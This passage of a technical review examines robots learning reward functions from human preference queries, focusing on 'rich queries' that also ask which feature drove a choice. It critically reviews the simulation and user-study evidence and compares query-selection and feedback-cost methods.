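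Another problem appears late in training, when the robot's reward estimate is nearly right. The most informative options are then the ones it can't yet rank, and Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, show geometrically that these tend to have rewards near zero. As a result, the person doesn't see better behaviour even though the robot's estimate is improving. Their method, CMA-ES-IG, draws options from a region that moves towards what the person has ranked highly, then spreads them out so that they are easy to tell apart.

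Fourteen people used three methods to teach robots handovers and gestures, ranking three options at a time. On a scale from 0 to 2, they gave CMA-ES-IG an average rank of 1.48. A version of it that moved towards preferred behaviour without spreading out the options got 0.89, and information gain came last at 0.63. But in simulation, information gain recovered the weights more accurately than CMA-ES-IG with 4 or 8 features, and less accurately with 16 or more. Information gain took 0.4 seconds to generate a query with 4 features and 6.3 seconds with 32, while CMA-ES-IG took about 5 milliseconds. For a car with seven features, the main argument against information gain is therefore that people don't enjoy teaching a robot when they see no progress.

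### How robots select queries in 2026

Information gain remains the usual starting point for choosing trajectories, and much of the recent work concerns where the trajectories come from. A fixed pool can lack the pair that would best resolve the robot's uncertainty. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates new trajectories from the robot's current belief. The robot draws many possible weight vectors, keeps a few that point in very different directions, and computes the best trajectory for each. It then scores every pair of these trajectories by information gain. Basu and colleagues also paired trajectories that were optimal for different rewards, but they fixed the 19 rewards in advance, whereas CRED draws new ones as the belief narrows.

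CRED also designs the environment. If a delivery robot's shortest route is entirely paved, no pair of routes will show whether the customer minds the robot crossing grass. The robot can instead ask about routes on a hypothetical version of the same street map, with grass on part of that route. Trying every possible environment would take too long, so an outer search uses *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the scores of the environments tried so far and uses it to pick the next one. For each environment, the inner procedure finds the best pair of trajectories.

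Tung and colleagues tested CRED on a simulated lunar lander, a robot carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and delivery routes, with ten simulated users for each. The final correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 respectively. Removing either the environment search or the belief-based trajectories lowered accuracy or slowed learning. Choosing environments at random also did worse, except that random routes in random environments were competitive with CRED on the delivery task. This was apparently because the random routes didn't have to reach the destination and so covered a wider range of features.

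People found those routes harder to interpret. In a study, 25 participants answered six questions per task with each method. The median correlation on the delivery task was 0.78 for CRED and 0.57 for random routes in random environments. On the coffee task it was 0.97 for CRED and 0.75 for the random routes, but this difference was not statistically significant. Participants rated CRED's comparisons easier (a median of 6.0 out of 7, compared with 4.5) and reported lower mental workload. The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so the study measured how well each method recovered an assigned preference. CRED's main drawback is computing time, because each environment under consideration needs its own set of optimal trajectories.

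In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) calculate the best question almost directly instead of scoring a pool of candidates. They represent a person's taste as a point in a space of options and assume that the person prefers options nearer to it. The best pair then lies on either side of the current estimate of that point, along the direction in which the estimate is most uncertain. In the usual noisy-rational model of how people answer, a larger difference in reward always makes the choice easier, so information gain may favour extreme pairs. Nadagouda and colleagues assume that people also become unreliable when two options are too different to compare easily, so their method keeps the options a moderate distance apart.

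Sometimes the robot already has demonstrations and knows or can guess which features they taught badly. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot keeps its belief about the well-taught features, discards its belief about the badly taught ones, and assumes that apparently irrelevant features have weights near zero. Its remaining uncertainty then concerns the badly taught features, so ordinary information gain selects pairs that differ on them. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, this improved the reward of the robot's chosen behaviour by 13.0% on average after five questions, compared with using information gain with the uncorrected belief. It also did better than keeping the uncorrected belief and scoring questions only by what they would reveal about the badly taught features, so the gain seems to come largely from discarding misleading evidence. If the robot wrongly discards its belief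 about a well-taught feature, it needs further questions to recover.

Two papers from September 2026 apply information gain to rewards with many more unknowns. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* introduces a way to sample whole neural-network reward functions from a belief, which makes it practical to compute a question's information gain. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, a simulated learner needed 958 random questions to reduce its error in predicting preferences to 10%, and 563 questions with information gain. It needed 413 with a rule that concentrates on cases near the boundary between preferring one option and preferring the other. That rule saved more than half of the questions, but 413 is still far more than most passengers would tolerate.

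### When the passenger says "I don't know"

So far the passenger has always given a reason. Basu and colleagues also tried letting people skip the feature question, in which case the car updates its belief from the comparison alone. To simulate this, they needed a rule for when someone would skip. They assumed that a person does so when all the features seem about equally responsible:

$$P(\text{skip} \mid \theta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \left|P(f \mid \theta) - \tfrac{1}{d}\right| \le \epsilon \text{ for every feature } f \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

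Here $d$ is the number of features, and a pilot study gave $\epsilon = 0.066$. With seven features, the passenger skips if the model gives every feature a probability between 0.077 and 0.209. The learner assumed $\beta_f = 2.5$ in these simulations, so if only speed differs between the trajectories, it must contribute more than about 0.18 to the difference in reward for the passenger to name it.

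Allowing skips seemed to help. For one set of true weights, averaged over 100 runs, the car's estimated probability of the true weights after 40 queries rose from 0.012 to 0.016. The total probability of all the weights close to the true ones rose from 0.6 to 0.8 (the paper also gives the 0.8 as 0.9).

A real passenger should skip a question when unsure, since a forced answer may reflect only habit. It is less clear why skipping should help in a simulation. If the learner's model of the answers is correct, even a very noisy answer carries a little information, so for a given set of questions, ignoring it can't help on average over the passengers the car considers possible. Skipping can still help for a particular passenger, and this result comes from only one passenger.

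Basu and colleagues then built the skip rule into query selection. For each pair of trajectories, the car identified the candidate weights under which a person would skip the feature question, and for those it counted only the volume that the comparison would remove. This should have steered the car away from questions that people wouldn't answer, but the probability of the true weights fell to 0.003 and that of the close weights to 0.23, about as bad as asking no feature questions.

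The authors were surprised, and suggest that volume removal interacts poorly with this model of the user. This is a conjecture, because they report no run that combined the skip rule with another way of selecting queries. But the formula could produce this effect. A comparison on its own has two possible answers and can score at most 1/2, while a full rich query can score up to 13/14. Suppose the car is already sure which trajectory the passenger will prefer, but the feature answer is close to random and just clear enough that nobody would skip. That question scores about 6/7. A comparison that splits the belief perfectly, but on which everyone would skip the feature question, scores only 1/2. The car would therefore pass over the better question to avoid a skip. Information gain would not have this problem, because it scores both questions by how many bits of information they give about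 the weights.

However, volume removal can work with a model of indecision. Bıyık and colleagues added an "About Equal" answer to the comparison, which becomes more likely as the rewards of the two trajectories get closer. The car accounted for this answer when choosing queries, and learning improved under both volume removal and information gain. One reason is that identical trajectories no longer score highest under volume removal, because the car predicts "About Equal" and the answers are no longer equally likely.

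Bıyık and colleagues' approach also differs in how the car uses the reply. The car treats "About Equal" as evidence that the two rewards are close. When they made the car ignore these replies, it learned more slowly on three of the four tasks. In the 2018 simulations, the car ignored skips. Under the skip rule, a passenger who says "I don't know" has no dominant reason for their preference, so a skip would rule out every candidate for whom one feature clearly decides the choice. Using that evidence would require some confidence that people skip for this reason, and not because they are tired or don't understand the list of features.

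## Gains in learning speed in simulation

Basu and colleagues first tested whether rich queries speed up learning on simulated passengers, because a researcher who sets a passenger's true weights can check them against what the car learns. They used 20 sets of true weights for the seven driving features. For each set, the car learned once from comparisons alone and once from rich queries, with a budget of up to 40 queries. They measured the result in four ways:

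- **Probability of the true weights.** This is the belief's value at the correct answer, $P(\theta_{GT})$.
- **Probability of similar weights.** This adds up the belief over all candidates whose dot product with the true weights is above 0.9. (A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and sums the results.) For vectors of length 1, that means an angle of less than about 26 degrees. In seven dimensions, only about one direction in 860 is that close.
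- **Dot product.** This compares the true weights with the single most probable candidate, $\hat\theta$.
- **Regret.** The car plans the best trajectory for $\hat\theta$ in a set of test environments $E$, and the researchers work out how much reward this loses by the true weights:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \theta_{GT}\cdot\big(\Phi(\xi^e_{GT}) - \Phi(\hat\xi^e)\big)$$

Here $\xi^e_{GT}$ and $\hat\xi^e$ are the best trajectories in environment $e$ for the true and the learned weights.

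These measures can give conflicting results. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) notes that weights can differ from the true ones and still lead to the best trajectory. For example, a car that misjudges how much its passenger dislikes reversing will drive no worse on a motorway, where it doesn't need to reverse. But regret depends on which environments the researchers test, so a mistake that has no effect in those may have a large effect elsewhere. *Do We Use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2022) reviewed the measures used in this field and found that both main classes can fail to show how good the learned behaviour is. Using four measures is therefore a strength of the 2018 design.

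### Passengers who never make mistakes

In the first experiment, the simulated passengers always picked the better trajectory and always named the feature that contributed most, and the car's learning algorithm assumed they would. Rich queries did better on all four measures.

| Measure | F(1, 778) | p | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true weights | 374.02 | < .0001 | 32% |
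| Probability of similar weights | 33.60 | < .0001 | 4% |
| Dot product | 4.89 | .02 | 0.6% |
| Regret | 10.14 | < .01 | 1.3% |

The F statistic compares the variation associated with query type to the remaining variation. The last column converts it into a rough effect size, $F/(F + 778)$, which is the share of the otherwise unexplained variation that query type accounts for. By this measure, rich queries had a large effect on how much probability the car gave the exact true weights, but a small effect on how well it would drive. This is plausible because much of the extra information may go into distinguishing candidate weights that would make the car drive almost identically.

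The p-values are also too low. The 778 fits an analysis of 800 data points, one for each combination of 20 sets of weights, two types of query and 20 query counts. (The error-free runs therefore probably stopped at 20 queries, and Basu's dissertation plots them over that range.) But the car's belief after 11 queries is its belief after 10 with one more answer added, so the points within a run are far from independent. The result for the true weights would probably still be significant under a stricter test, but the one for the dot product might not be.

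### Passengers who make mistakes

Basu and colleagues then had the simulated passengers make errors at realistic rates, and again gave the car those rates. They ran each combination of true weights and query type 100 times, for a total of 4,000 runs. Rich queries again performed best on every measure (all F > 335, all p < .0001).

With roughly 100,000 data points, though, an F of 335 could come from a difference that explains only 0.3% of the variation. Running a simulation more times can make any real difference statistically significant, however small. These tests show that the advantage is not due to chance, but they give little information about its size.

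Basu and colleagues plot learning curves but don't state how many plain comparisons one rich query replaces, which would be the natural measure of the gain. The closest figures come from the simulations of skipped questions, where weights similar to the true ones got a probability of 0.6 with feature questions and 0.23 in the variant that did about as badly as asking no feature questions. This gap is big, but it is for one simulated passenger, and we can't tell from it how many more comparisons would have closed it.

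The reported error rates for the simulated passengers are also inconsistent. In a pilot study, people made fewer mistakes in the comparison half of a rich query than in a plain comparison, so the researchers gave the two groups of simulated passengers different rationality coefficients for comparisons. In the text, $\beta^{c1}$ is the coefficient for the comparison-only group and $\beta^{c2}$ is the coefficient for the rich-query group. But a figure caption gives $\beta^{c1} = 5$ and $\beta^{c2} = 2$, which would make the comparison-only passengers more accurate, the reverse of the pilot result. The dissertation has the same inconsistency.

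The caption probably swaps the two labels, because the pilot estimates were 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for rich queries, close to the simulation's values of 2 and 5. If so, part of the measured gain was built into the simulation, and that part could be large. Suppose two candidates are equally likely, one favoring A by 0.5 and the other favoring B by 0.5. A comparison gives 0.16 bits at $\beta = 2$ and 0.61 bits at $\beta = 5$. The car using rich queries would get nearly four times as much information from the comparison alone, before any feature answer. If the caption is correct, rich queries won despite noisier comparison answers, and the result is stronger than it looks.

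The error-free experiment doesn't have this problem, since both groups answered comparisons perfectly. It is the cleaner evidence that the feature answers themselves help.

### When the car misjudges its passenger

In those two experiments, the car's model was given the exact reliability of the answers, which would not be available for a real car. So Basu and colleagues varied how reliably the simulated passengers answered feature questions while keeping $\beta_f = 2.5$ in the car's model. According to the dissertation's plots, the passengers' actual values were 0.01 (practically random), 2.5 and 30 (practically perfect). Their answers to comparisons were always free of errors.

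When the feature answers were random, performance was about the same as with comparison-only learning. At the upper end, it was about the same as learning from error-free passengers, because a passenger at 30 almost always names the feature that contributed most. The car gives each answer less weight than it should, but the answers are consistent and their effects add up.

The lower end is more surprising, because random answers do harm if the car treats them as informative. In the worked example with $\beta_f = 2$, the candidate who cares mostly about speed names speed with probability 0.82, and the one who cares mostly about distance names speed with probability 0.43. If the passenger picks features by coin toss and says "speed" once and "distance" once, the joint probability of these answers is 0.15 for the first candidate and 0.24 for the second. The two answers therefore shift the odds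 towards the second candidate by a factor of 1.6, even though they are meaningless. If the car had assumed $\beta_f = 5$, the factor would have been almost 10.

Two design choices probably limited the damage. The assumed value of 2.5 was cautious, below the 3.8 that the pilot suggested. The car also treated comparisons as error-free and ruled out every candidate that contradicted one, so bad feature answers could mislead it only about the remaining candidates. A passenger who answers both kinds of question carelessly could do more harm, but this experiment doesn't cover that case.

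In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) simulated people who taught a robot which colours of square to walk on, by demonstrations, comparisons or stopping the robot partway. Like earlier work, they found that trusting people too much is the worse mistake. Overestimating $\beta$ raised regret, while underestimating it did little harm. They also show that one mistake can count more heavily against the true reward when the robot assumes a higher $\beta$. If someone picks an option that is worse than the best one by $\Delta$, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most $e^{-\beta\Delta}$. For a mistake of size 1, this bound is 0.37 if the robot assumes $\beta = 1$, and 0.007 if it assumes $\beta = 5$.

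*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same asymmetry for demonstrations, where slightly underestimating the expert's rationality seemed better than overestimating it.

In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, underestimating how reliable people's feedback was also left the learned weights further from the true ones, though the robot behaved about as well. Robots that chose which kind of feedback to request asked for too few comparisons when people were much better at them than the robots assumed. A car that underestimates how reliable its passenger's explanations are might likewise pick pairs of trajectories that make poor use of the feature question.

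Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating $\beta$ separately for each kind of feedback, by asking people to respond according to a reward the researchers give them. In a test with seven people, this significantly improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02), which the researchers had made hard to give, but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The result supports giving feature answers their own coefficient, as Basu and colleagues did, though Ghosal and colleagues didn't test feature questions. Feature questions may even need more than one coefficient, since naming the deciding feature is presumably harder when two features are nearly tied. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes methods that vary $\beta$ with the annotator's expertise or with the difficulty of the question, judged for instance by how long someone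 takes to answer.

### Counting questions instead of queries

All the 2018 results compare rich queries with an equal number of comparisons. But each rich query contains two questions, so after 20 queries a passenger given rich queries has answered 40 questions, twice as many as a passenger given only comparisons. Basu and colleagues don't report the stricter test of 20 rich queries against 40 comparisons.

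It isn't obvious whether rich queries would beat plain comparisons if each question were counted separately. In the earlier example, where one trajectory is faster and the other keeps more distance, the comparison alone gave 0.59 bits and the full rich query gave 0.79. Asking the same comparison twice would also give 0.79 bits if the passenger's mistakes were independent. The feature question therefore adds as much information here as a second comparison, and the rich query's whole advantage comes from counting two questions as one.

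The feature question provides more information when there are seven features to choose from. However, the comparison-only method in the car simulation chose its pairs by volume removal, and it might have performed better with information gain. Rich queries might also have improved with information gain, so the size of the gap under this better rule is unknown.

Counting questions also slightly overstates the effort of rich queries, because someone who has just watched two trajectories can give a reason without watching anything else, whereas a new comparison means watching two more clips. Suppose the feature question takes $k$ times as much effort as a comparison. Rich queries then save effort only if the car task requires fewer than $1/(1+k)$ times as many of them as comparisons. If the two questions take equal effort, the number of queries must fall by more than half. If the feature question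 takes a quarter of the effort, the number must fall by more than 20%.

Feedback is probably best measured by the time or effort it takes. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that researchers can measure the volume of feedback by time per query as well as by counts. *Beyond Labels* (2026), which concerns ranking and selection questions about images, fits a model to people's response times to estimate how many seconds each question will take to answer, and picks questions by information per expected second.

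*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) did something similar for robots that can ask for demonstrations, corrections, comparisons or good-or-bad verdicts. It set the costs of these queries at 20, 15, 10 and 5 respectively and plotted the robot's error against cumulative cost. When the robot took cost into account, it asked for more of the low-cost verdicts. The costs were illustrative, and the robot divided information by the logarithm of the cost, so a demonstration counted as only 1.9 times as costly as a verdict instead of four times. Still, a similar plot for rich queries, with measured times as the costs, would answer the question that the 2018 curves leave open.

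*Asking Smarter Questions* also avoids the counting problem, by using knowledge about features without asking an extra question. Every query is a single comparison, so the gains from correcting the robot's belief are per question. They averaged 11.3% after ten queries. The largest was 30.8%, after four queries in one kitchen task where the robot had learned two features badly from the demonstrations.

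The same simulations show a risk in concentrating on features. In some runs, the robot also told the simulated person to judge only by the badly taught features. When there was one such feature, this helped at first, but performance later declined. The answers kept increasing that feature's weight, and because the weight vector had a maximum length, the other weights shrank. The answers also didn't show how the person would trade one feature off against another. A rich query avoids this because the person still compares whole trajectories before singling out a feature.

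### What the simulated passengers had in common with the car

Every simulated passenger in the 2018 experiments had a reward that was a weighted sum of the car's own seven features, so the form of reward the car learned always matched the passenger's. Real passengers may care about features missing from the list and may want a particular speed rather than simply more or less of it. Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, compared three forms of reward, including one in which the robot also learns which value of a feature the teacher wants, and found that a robot typically learns best when its form of reward matches its teacher's.

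A mismatch could hurt rich queries more than plain comparisons. For example, a passenger who likes a moderate speed would prefer the faster trajectory when both are slow and the slower one when both are fast. With comparisons alone, the evidence for and against speed would roughly cancel, leaving a weight near zero. With rich queries, the passenger would also keep naming speed as the reason, and those answers would push the car towards a large positive or negative weight, either of which would be wrong.

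*Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) provides some support from a different setup for the idea that reasons speed up learning. Simulated users marked which steps of a trajectory mattered most for their preference, and this also made learning faster. Users don't need to share the robot's list of features to mark a step, but the mark can be ambiguous. For example, marking the moment of overtaking leaves open whether the speed or the gap was at fault.

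## Effort and accuracy when people answer

The simulated passengers never got tired or missed anything, and they always knew their own weights. In a real car, the value of a feature question depends on how well people answer it and how much effort that takes. The main evidence on rich queries comes from two small studies by Basu and colleagues, a pilot and a test with ten students. Other researchers have measured how people cope with related questions.

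### Does the feature question improve the comparisons?

In the pilot, Basu and colleagues estimated the reward weights of a few people, then asked them about pairs of trajectories in different environments. They found the rationality coefficients that made the answers most likely. The average estimates, which guided the noisy simulations, were 1.6 for plain comparisons, 5.65 for the comparisons in rich queries and 3.8 for feature answers.

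If one trajectory is better by 0.5, the noisy-rational model predicts that a person with a coefficient of 1.6 will pick the worse one 31% of the time, compared with 6% for a person with a coefficient of 5.65. For feature answers, where the coefficient is 3.8, the chance of naming a feature depends on all the others. If one feature contributed 0.5 to the difference in reward and the other six contributed 0.1 each, people would name the biggest contributor 43% of the time, about three times as often as if they guessed. If it contributed 1.0 instead, they would name it 84% of the time.

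The improvement in comparisons surprised Basu and colleagues. Their main explanation is that the pairs in rich queries were easier, since the selection rule had picked trajectories that differed on only a few features. The feature question itself may also have helped. The pilot users tended to agree that answering feature questions made them better at comparing trajectories (average 6.0 out of 7). Someone who expects to give a reason may watch more carefully, and a list of features reminds them what to look for.

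The easier-pairs explanation requires a reason that the noisy-rational model leaves out. The model's rationality coefficient already allows for how much better one trajectory is, so an obvious choice produces fewer mistakes without raising the coefficient. The pairs in rich queries also had small overall differences, which should have made them harder. If people did find them easier, it may be because two trajectories that differ only in speed are simpler to compare than two that also differ in distance and lane position, which require the person to trade features off against each other.

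A higher coefficient doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes overall. The model predicts mistakes 24% of the time with a coefficient of 5.65 and a reward difference of 0.2, but only 17% of the time with a coefficient of 1.6 and a reward difference of 1.

Part of the gap could also come from errors in the estimated weights. The researchers could identify mistakes only by comparing answers with the person's estimated weights, so an error in the weights looks like an error by the person. If two trajectories differ only in speed, the weight on speed just needs the right sign to predict the answer, but if they differ on five features, the prediction depends on the proportions between five weights. Badly estimated weights would lower the coefficient more for plain comparisons than for rich queries, even if people answered both equally well.

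One person could also greatly raise an average taken over only a few people. If all of someone's answers agree with their estimated weights, a higher coefficient always fits better, so their estimate is the highest value the researchers tried.

The pilot can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the pairs, because it changed both at once. Separating them would take an experiment with four conditions, of which the pilot covered two:

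| | Comparison only | Comparison and feature question |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs selected for plain comparisons | 1.6 | not tested |
| Pairs selected for rich queries | not tested | 5.65 |

If the feature question makes people pay closer attention, accuracy should be higher in the right-hand column for both kinds of pair. If the improvement comes from the pairs, accuracy should be higher in the bottom row whether or not people are asked the question. Both effects could occur together. The researchers could also ask the feature question without warning, after people had chosen. An unexpected question can't have influenced that choice, so any remaining benefit would have to come from practice on earlier questions. To avoid relying on estimated weights, they could show some pairs twice and count how often people repeat their answer.

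Other studies make the easier-pairs explanation plausible, since the choice of trajectories can change how easy people find the task even without feature questions. In a study by Dennler and colleagues, 14 people taught robots handovers and gestures and rated ease of use from 0 to 8. CMA-ES-IG, which spreads its options out, averaged 5.50, and the version that doesn't averaged 4.87 (p = 0.016). Tung and colleagues also found that their method of selecting trajectories made choices feel easier. But the options in the handover study were easier to rank because they were further apart, whereas the pairs in the 2018 rich queries were close together. The ratings also measure how easy the task felt, and people can find a question easy and still answer it badly.

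### Ten students and two learned driving styles

The 2018 user study tested whether rich queries lead to driving that people like better. Basu and colleagues recruited ten undergraduate and graduate students, all with at least a year of driving experience. Each answered 20 comparison queries and 20 rich queries, and could skip a question when unsure. The car learned a separate reward function from each set. For each of ten new traffic situations, the students then saw the best trajectory under each learned reward, chose the one they preferred and rated both.

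They chose the trajectory learned from rich queries 74% of the time. It also got higher ratings on all four statements:

| Statement | F(1, 175) | p | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches what I want the car to do | 11.52 | < .001 | 6% |
| Is what I would expect the car to do | 10.00 | < .01 | 5% |
| I would like to ride in the car | 14.41 | < .001 | 8% |
| Right combination of safety and efficiency | 15.05 | < .001 | 8% |

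The last column gives the same rough effect size used for the simulations, $F/(F + 175)$. These effects are modest but larger than the 1.3% for regret with error-free simulated passengers, and they come from people judging the driving itself.

With ten people and ten situations, 74% means about 74 choices out of 100. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 65 to 83% if those choices were independent, but each student judged the same two reward functions ten times. If the car learned one student's taste well from rich queries, that student would prefer the result in most situations. The real sample is closer to ten pairs of reward functions, so the interval should be wider and the p-values in the table are probably too low. The four similar statements about the same trajectories also aren't four separate confirmations.

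The study also has the same confound as the pilot. The rich queries used different pairs of trajectories from the plain comparisons, so the car may have learned better partly because the students answered the comparisons in the rich queries more accurately. As in the simulations, the budget also counted queries, not answers, so rich queries allowed up to twice as many answers. The result supports combining feature questions with the pairs selected for them, given an equal number of queries, but it doesn't show how much the feature answers contributed.

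Afterwards, the students rated their experience on a 7-point scale. They rated feature questions 5.8 for usefulness, 5.9 for making the car's workings more transparent, and 6.3 for improving their ability to compare trajectories. Basu and colleagues also report an average of 6.0 over all five statements about the experience, which is hard to interpret because two of the statements were negative. One said that the method with feature questions was annoying, and the other said that the student liked not having to answer them. If the average includes these ratings unreversed, a high score partly means that people were annoyed. Basu and colleagues don't mention reversing them. The three positive ratings average exactly 6.0, so the overall figure may leave out the negative statements.

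Basu and colleagues say the students were willing to answer feature questions even if it meant extra work, and they cite the statement about liking not having to answer as support. That statement doesn't measure willingness, because a person can like having fewer questions and still be willing to answer them. Basu and colleagues also don't report its average rating.

Most students also thought the car that asked about features was more intelligent, effective and trustworthy. In the kitchen-skills study by Cakmak and Thomaz, most people also considered feature questions the smartest, partly because they were "more abstract". Their rankings for ease didn't differ significantly between types of question (p = 0.21), though seven people put feature questions last and five put them first. One participant said the feature question "actually made me think".

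Another person couldn't answer yes or no when asked whether the robot could pour from different heights, because "it depended". Most people gave a plain yes or no anyway, and some added the missing conditions only in the questionnaire because they didn't trust the robot to understand a longer answer. Cakmak and Thomaz therefore recommend that robots accept answers such as "sometimes". A rich query avoids some of this difficulty because it asks about two particular trajectories. But a passenger who preferred one for its speed, given how close the other car was, still has to pick a single feature.

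The 2018 study didn't record how long people took to answer, and it didn't use a standard workload scale such as the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire about mental demand, physical demand, effort and frustration. It also didn't check whether the feature a student named was the one that had decided the choice. The pilot's coefficient of 3.8 is the closest thing to such a check, but it comes from a few people and depends on their estimated weights.

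Researchers could check whether people's answers are accurate by having them answer according to supplied feature weights, as Ghosal and colleagues recommend for other kinds of feedback. This would test whether people can work out which feature contributed most, but not whether they know their own reasons. Researchers could also show a second pair of trajectories that match on the feature the person named but are otherwise unchanged. If the person named speed, for example, and speed did decide the choice, the preference should weaken or disappear when both cars go equally fast.

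### What people overlook

A person can't name a feature they didn't notice. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) studied what people notice when they compare robot trajectories. They first asked 12 people to judge 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm picks up a can and places it in a bin. The participants then watched a recording of their screen and talked through their decisions.

Many people didn't know at first what to judge by. One treated a knocked-over can as a serious fault, then cared less about it after seeing that the arm could push a can over and still pick it up. Such changes are a problem for reward learning, which usually assumes that a person's weights stay the same from the first question to the last. Another person missed a small collision between the can and the table. The session took only about 15 minutes on average, but some people got bored, and one called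 it "incredibly tedious".

Lyu and colleagues then built an interface, also called FARPLS, to help with these problems. It measures 11 features of each trajectory, including collisions, speed, path length and the angle at which the arm holds the can. For each trajectory in a pair, it finds the feature that is furthest from the collection's average and charts where both trajectories fall on that feature. Buttons replay key moments, such as a collision or the arm letting go.

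The system shows widely differing pairs early on so that people can form their criteria. After about every ten new pairs, it repeats an old one, then encourages the person if the two answers match or suggests a break if they don't. Although it never asks anyone to name a feature, it is relevant to rich queries because it tests whether drawing attention to features makes comparisons more reliable.

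In the evaluation, 21 people used FARPLS and another 21 used a plain interface with two videos and a progress bar. Each person judged 105 different pairs and ten repeats.

| Measure | Plain interface | FARPLS | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a repeated pair | 79% | 89% | 0.005 |
| Total time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s | 0.002 |
| Mental challenge (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 | 0.44 |
| Confidence in the answers (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 | 0.20 |
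| Easy to establish criteria (1 to 7) | 4.67 | 5.62 | 0.02 |
| Boring (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.19 | 0.04 |

People using FARPLS were more consistent (89% versus 79% with the plain interface) but took 39% longer, or roughly 16 seconds per pair instead of 12. If every answer is a choice between two options and people make independent mistakes at a constant rate, these figures correspond to mistakes in about 6% of answers with FARPLS and 12% with the plain interface. An answer then carries at most 0.68 bits with FARPLS and 0.47 bits with the plain interface, which makes about 2.5 and 2.4 bits per minute. By this rough estimate, FARPLS users give better answers but teach the robot no faster. The benefit is that they need to give fewer answers and are less bored while giving them.

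In interviews, 18 of the 21 people who had used the plain interface said they had overlooked power usage, and 14 said they had overlooked contact force. Neither is visible in a video. Some had also missed visible features, with eight missing the can's orientation and seven the speed, but nobody said they had missed collisions. They were still about as confident in their answers as the FARPLS users, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that they were overconfident.

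A feature answer in a rich query therefore reflects what the passenger noticed as well as what they care about. If a third of passengers don't notice the speed, they won't name it, and the car will underestimate how much speed matters to them. The list of features in the question may partly correct this by prompting people to look for speed next time. The improvement in consistency with FARPLS therefore lends some support to the idea that the feature question sharpened attention in the 2018 pilot.

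The support is weak, because FARPLS changed several things at once. The charts, the replay buttons, the order of the pairs and the messages about consistency could each explain the improvement. The two groups also judged different selections from the 435 possible pairs. Consistent answers aren't necessarily correct, either. The charts highlight whichever feature is most unusual, and someone who followed them would be very consistent without expressing their own preferences. FARPLS users said the extra information wasn't distracting, rating it 2.8 out of 7 for "distracting". Lyu and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the answers, so it is unknown whether a robot would have learned more from them.

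### The time it takes to give a reason

Cakmak and Thomaz timed the robot's questions as well as the answers. The robot took 14.1 seconds on average to perform a skill and ask whether it had done it correctly, but only 9.6 seconds to ask a feature question, including a movement to show what it meant. Feature questions took more thought and longer to answer, so the whole exchange took about 17 seconds in both cases. In a rich query, the question can be just a list on a screen.

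The answer times give a rough idea of how many queries a feature question must save to be worth asking. Feature answers took an average of 4.1 or 7.2 seconds, depending on whether people who needed the question repeated are included. A comparison took about 12 seconds with the plain interface in the can-sorting study, so a feature answer takes 0.35 to 0.6 times as long. By the earlier threshold of $1/(1+k)$, rich queries would save time if they cut the number of queries by more than 26 to 38%. However, the times come from different tasks, and choosing one of seven features probably takes longer than answering yes or no.

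Giving reasons adds less effort when the comparison itself is slow. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators compared two long responses from a language model. They took 419 seconds on average to choose the better one, and 455 seconds, only 9% longer, when they also marked passages in both. According to the paper, the difference was small because people had to read carefully and work out their reasons anyway. Two short clips of a car take much less effort to compare, so a passenger may not have put a reason into words before the car asks for one.

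Time per label can be misleading when people give several labels for each pair of trajectories. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name the aspects on which to compare two robot trajectories, such as speed or carefulness, and pick a winner on each. This was about 50% faster per label than choosing an overall winner, because people watched the videos once and then gave several labels. But in a task where a robot put toast on a plate, people gave 1,477 labels for 295 pairs, or about five per pair. Even if each label took half as long, a pair would take two and a half times as long as a single overall choice. Whether that is efficient depends on how much the robot learns from each extra label.

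For some people, the total effort matters more than the rate. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis how fast an assistive robot should move in a kitchen, how often it should notify them and how far away it should stay. Each participant tried three ways of answering, in varying order, while watching recorded videos.

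People took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average to choose settings directly on a questionnaire, and 6 minutes 16 seconds to describe what they liked and disliked in their own words. A full set of pairwise comparisons would have needed 153 questions, but people had answered about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes. They also gave the comparisons higher workload scores than free description on every part of the NASA-TLX.

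This test put comparisons at a disadvantage because the system asked about every pair of settings instead of selecting informative ones. But even 20 comparisons, at about 44 seconds each, would have taken nearly 15 minutes. The questionnaire was quick because the robot had only three features, each with a few levels that people could understand. A passenger can choose "slow" for speed but would struggle to say how much speed they would give up for an extra metre of distance, which is the kind of trade-off that reward weights describe. If a feature question adds 4 to 7 seconds to a 44-second comparison, it needs to reduce the number of queries by only about 8 to 14% to make up for the added time.

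Two experiments from 2026 measured workload when the robot's questions concerned a feature it was unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, naming that feature when asking for a demonstration did not significantly change workload, which was low in every condition. *Asking Smarter Questions* reports lower overall workload for people answering comparisons than for a separate group who guided the robot's arm by hand.

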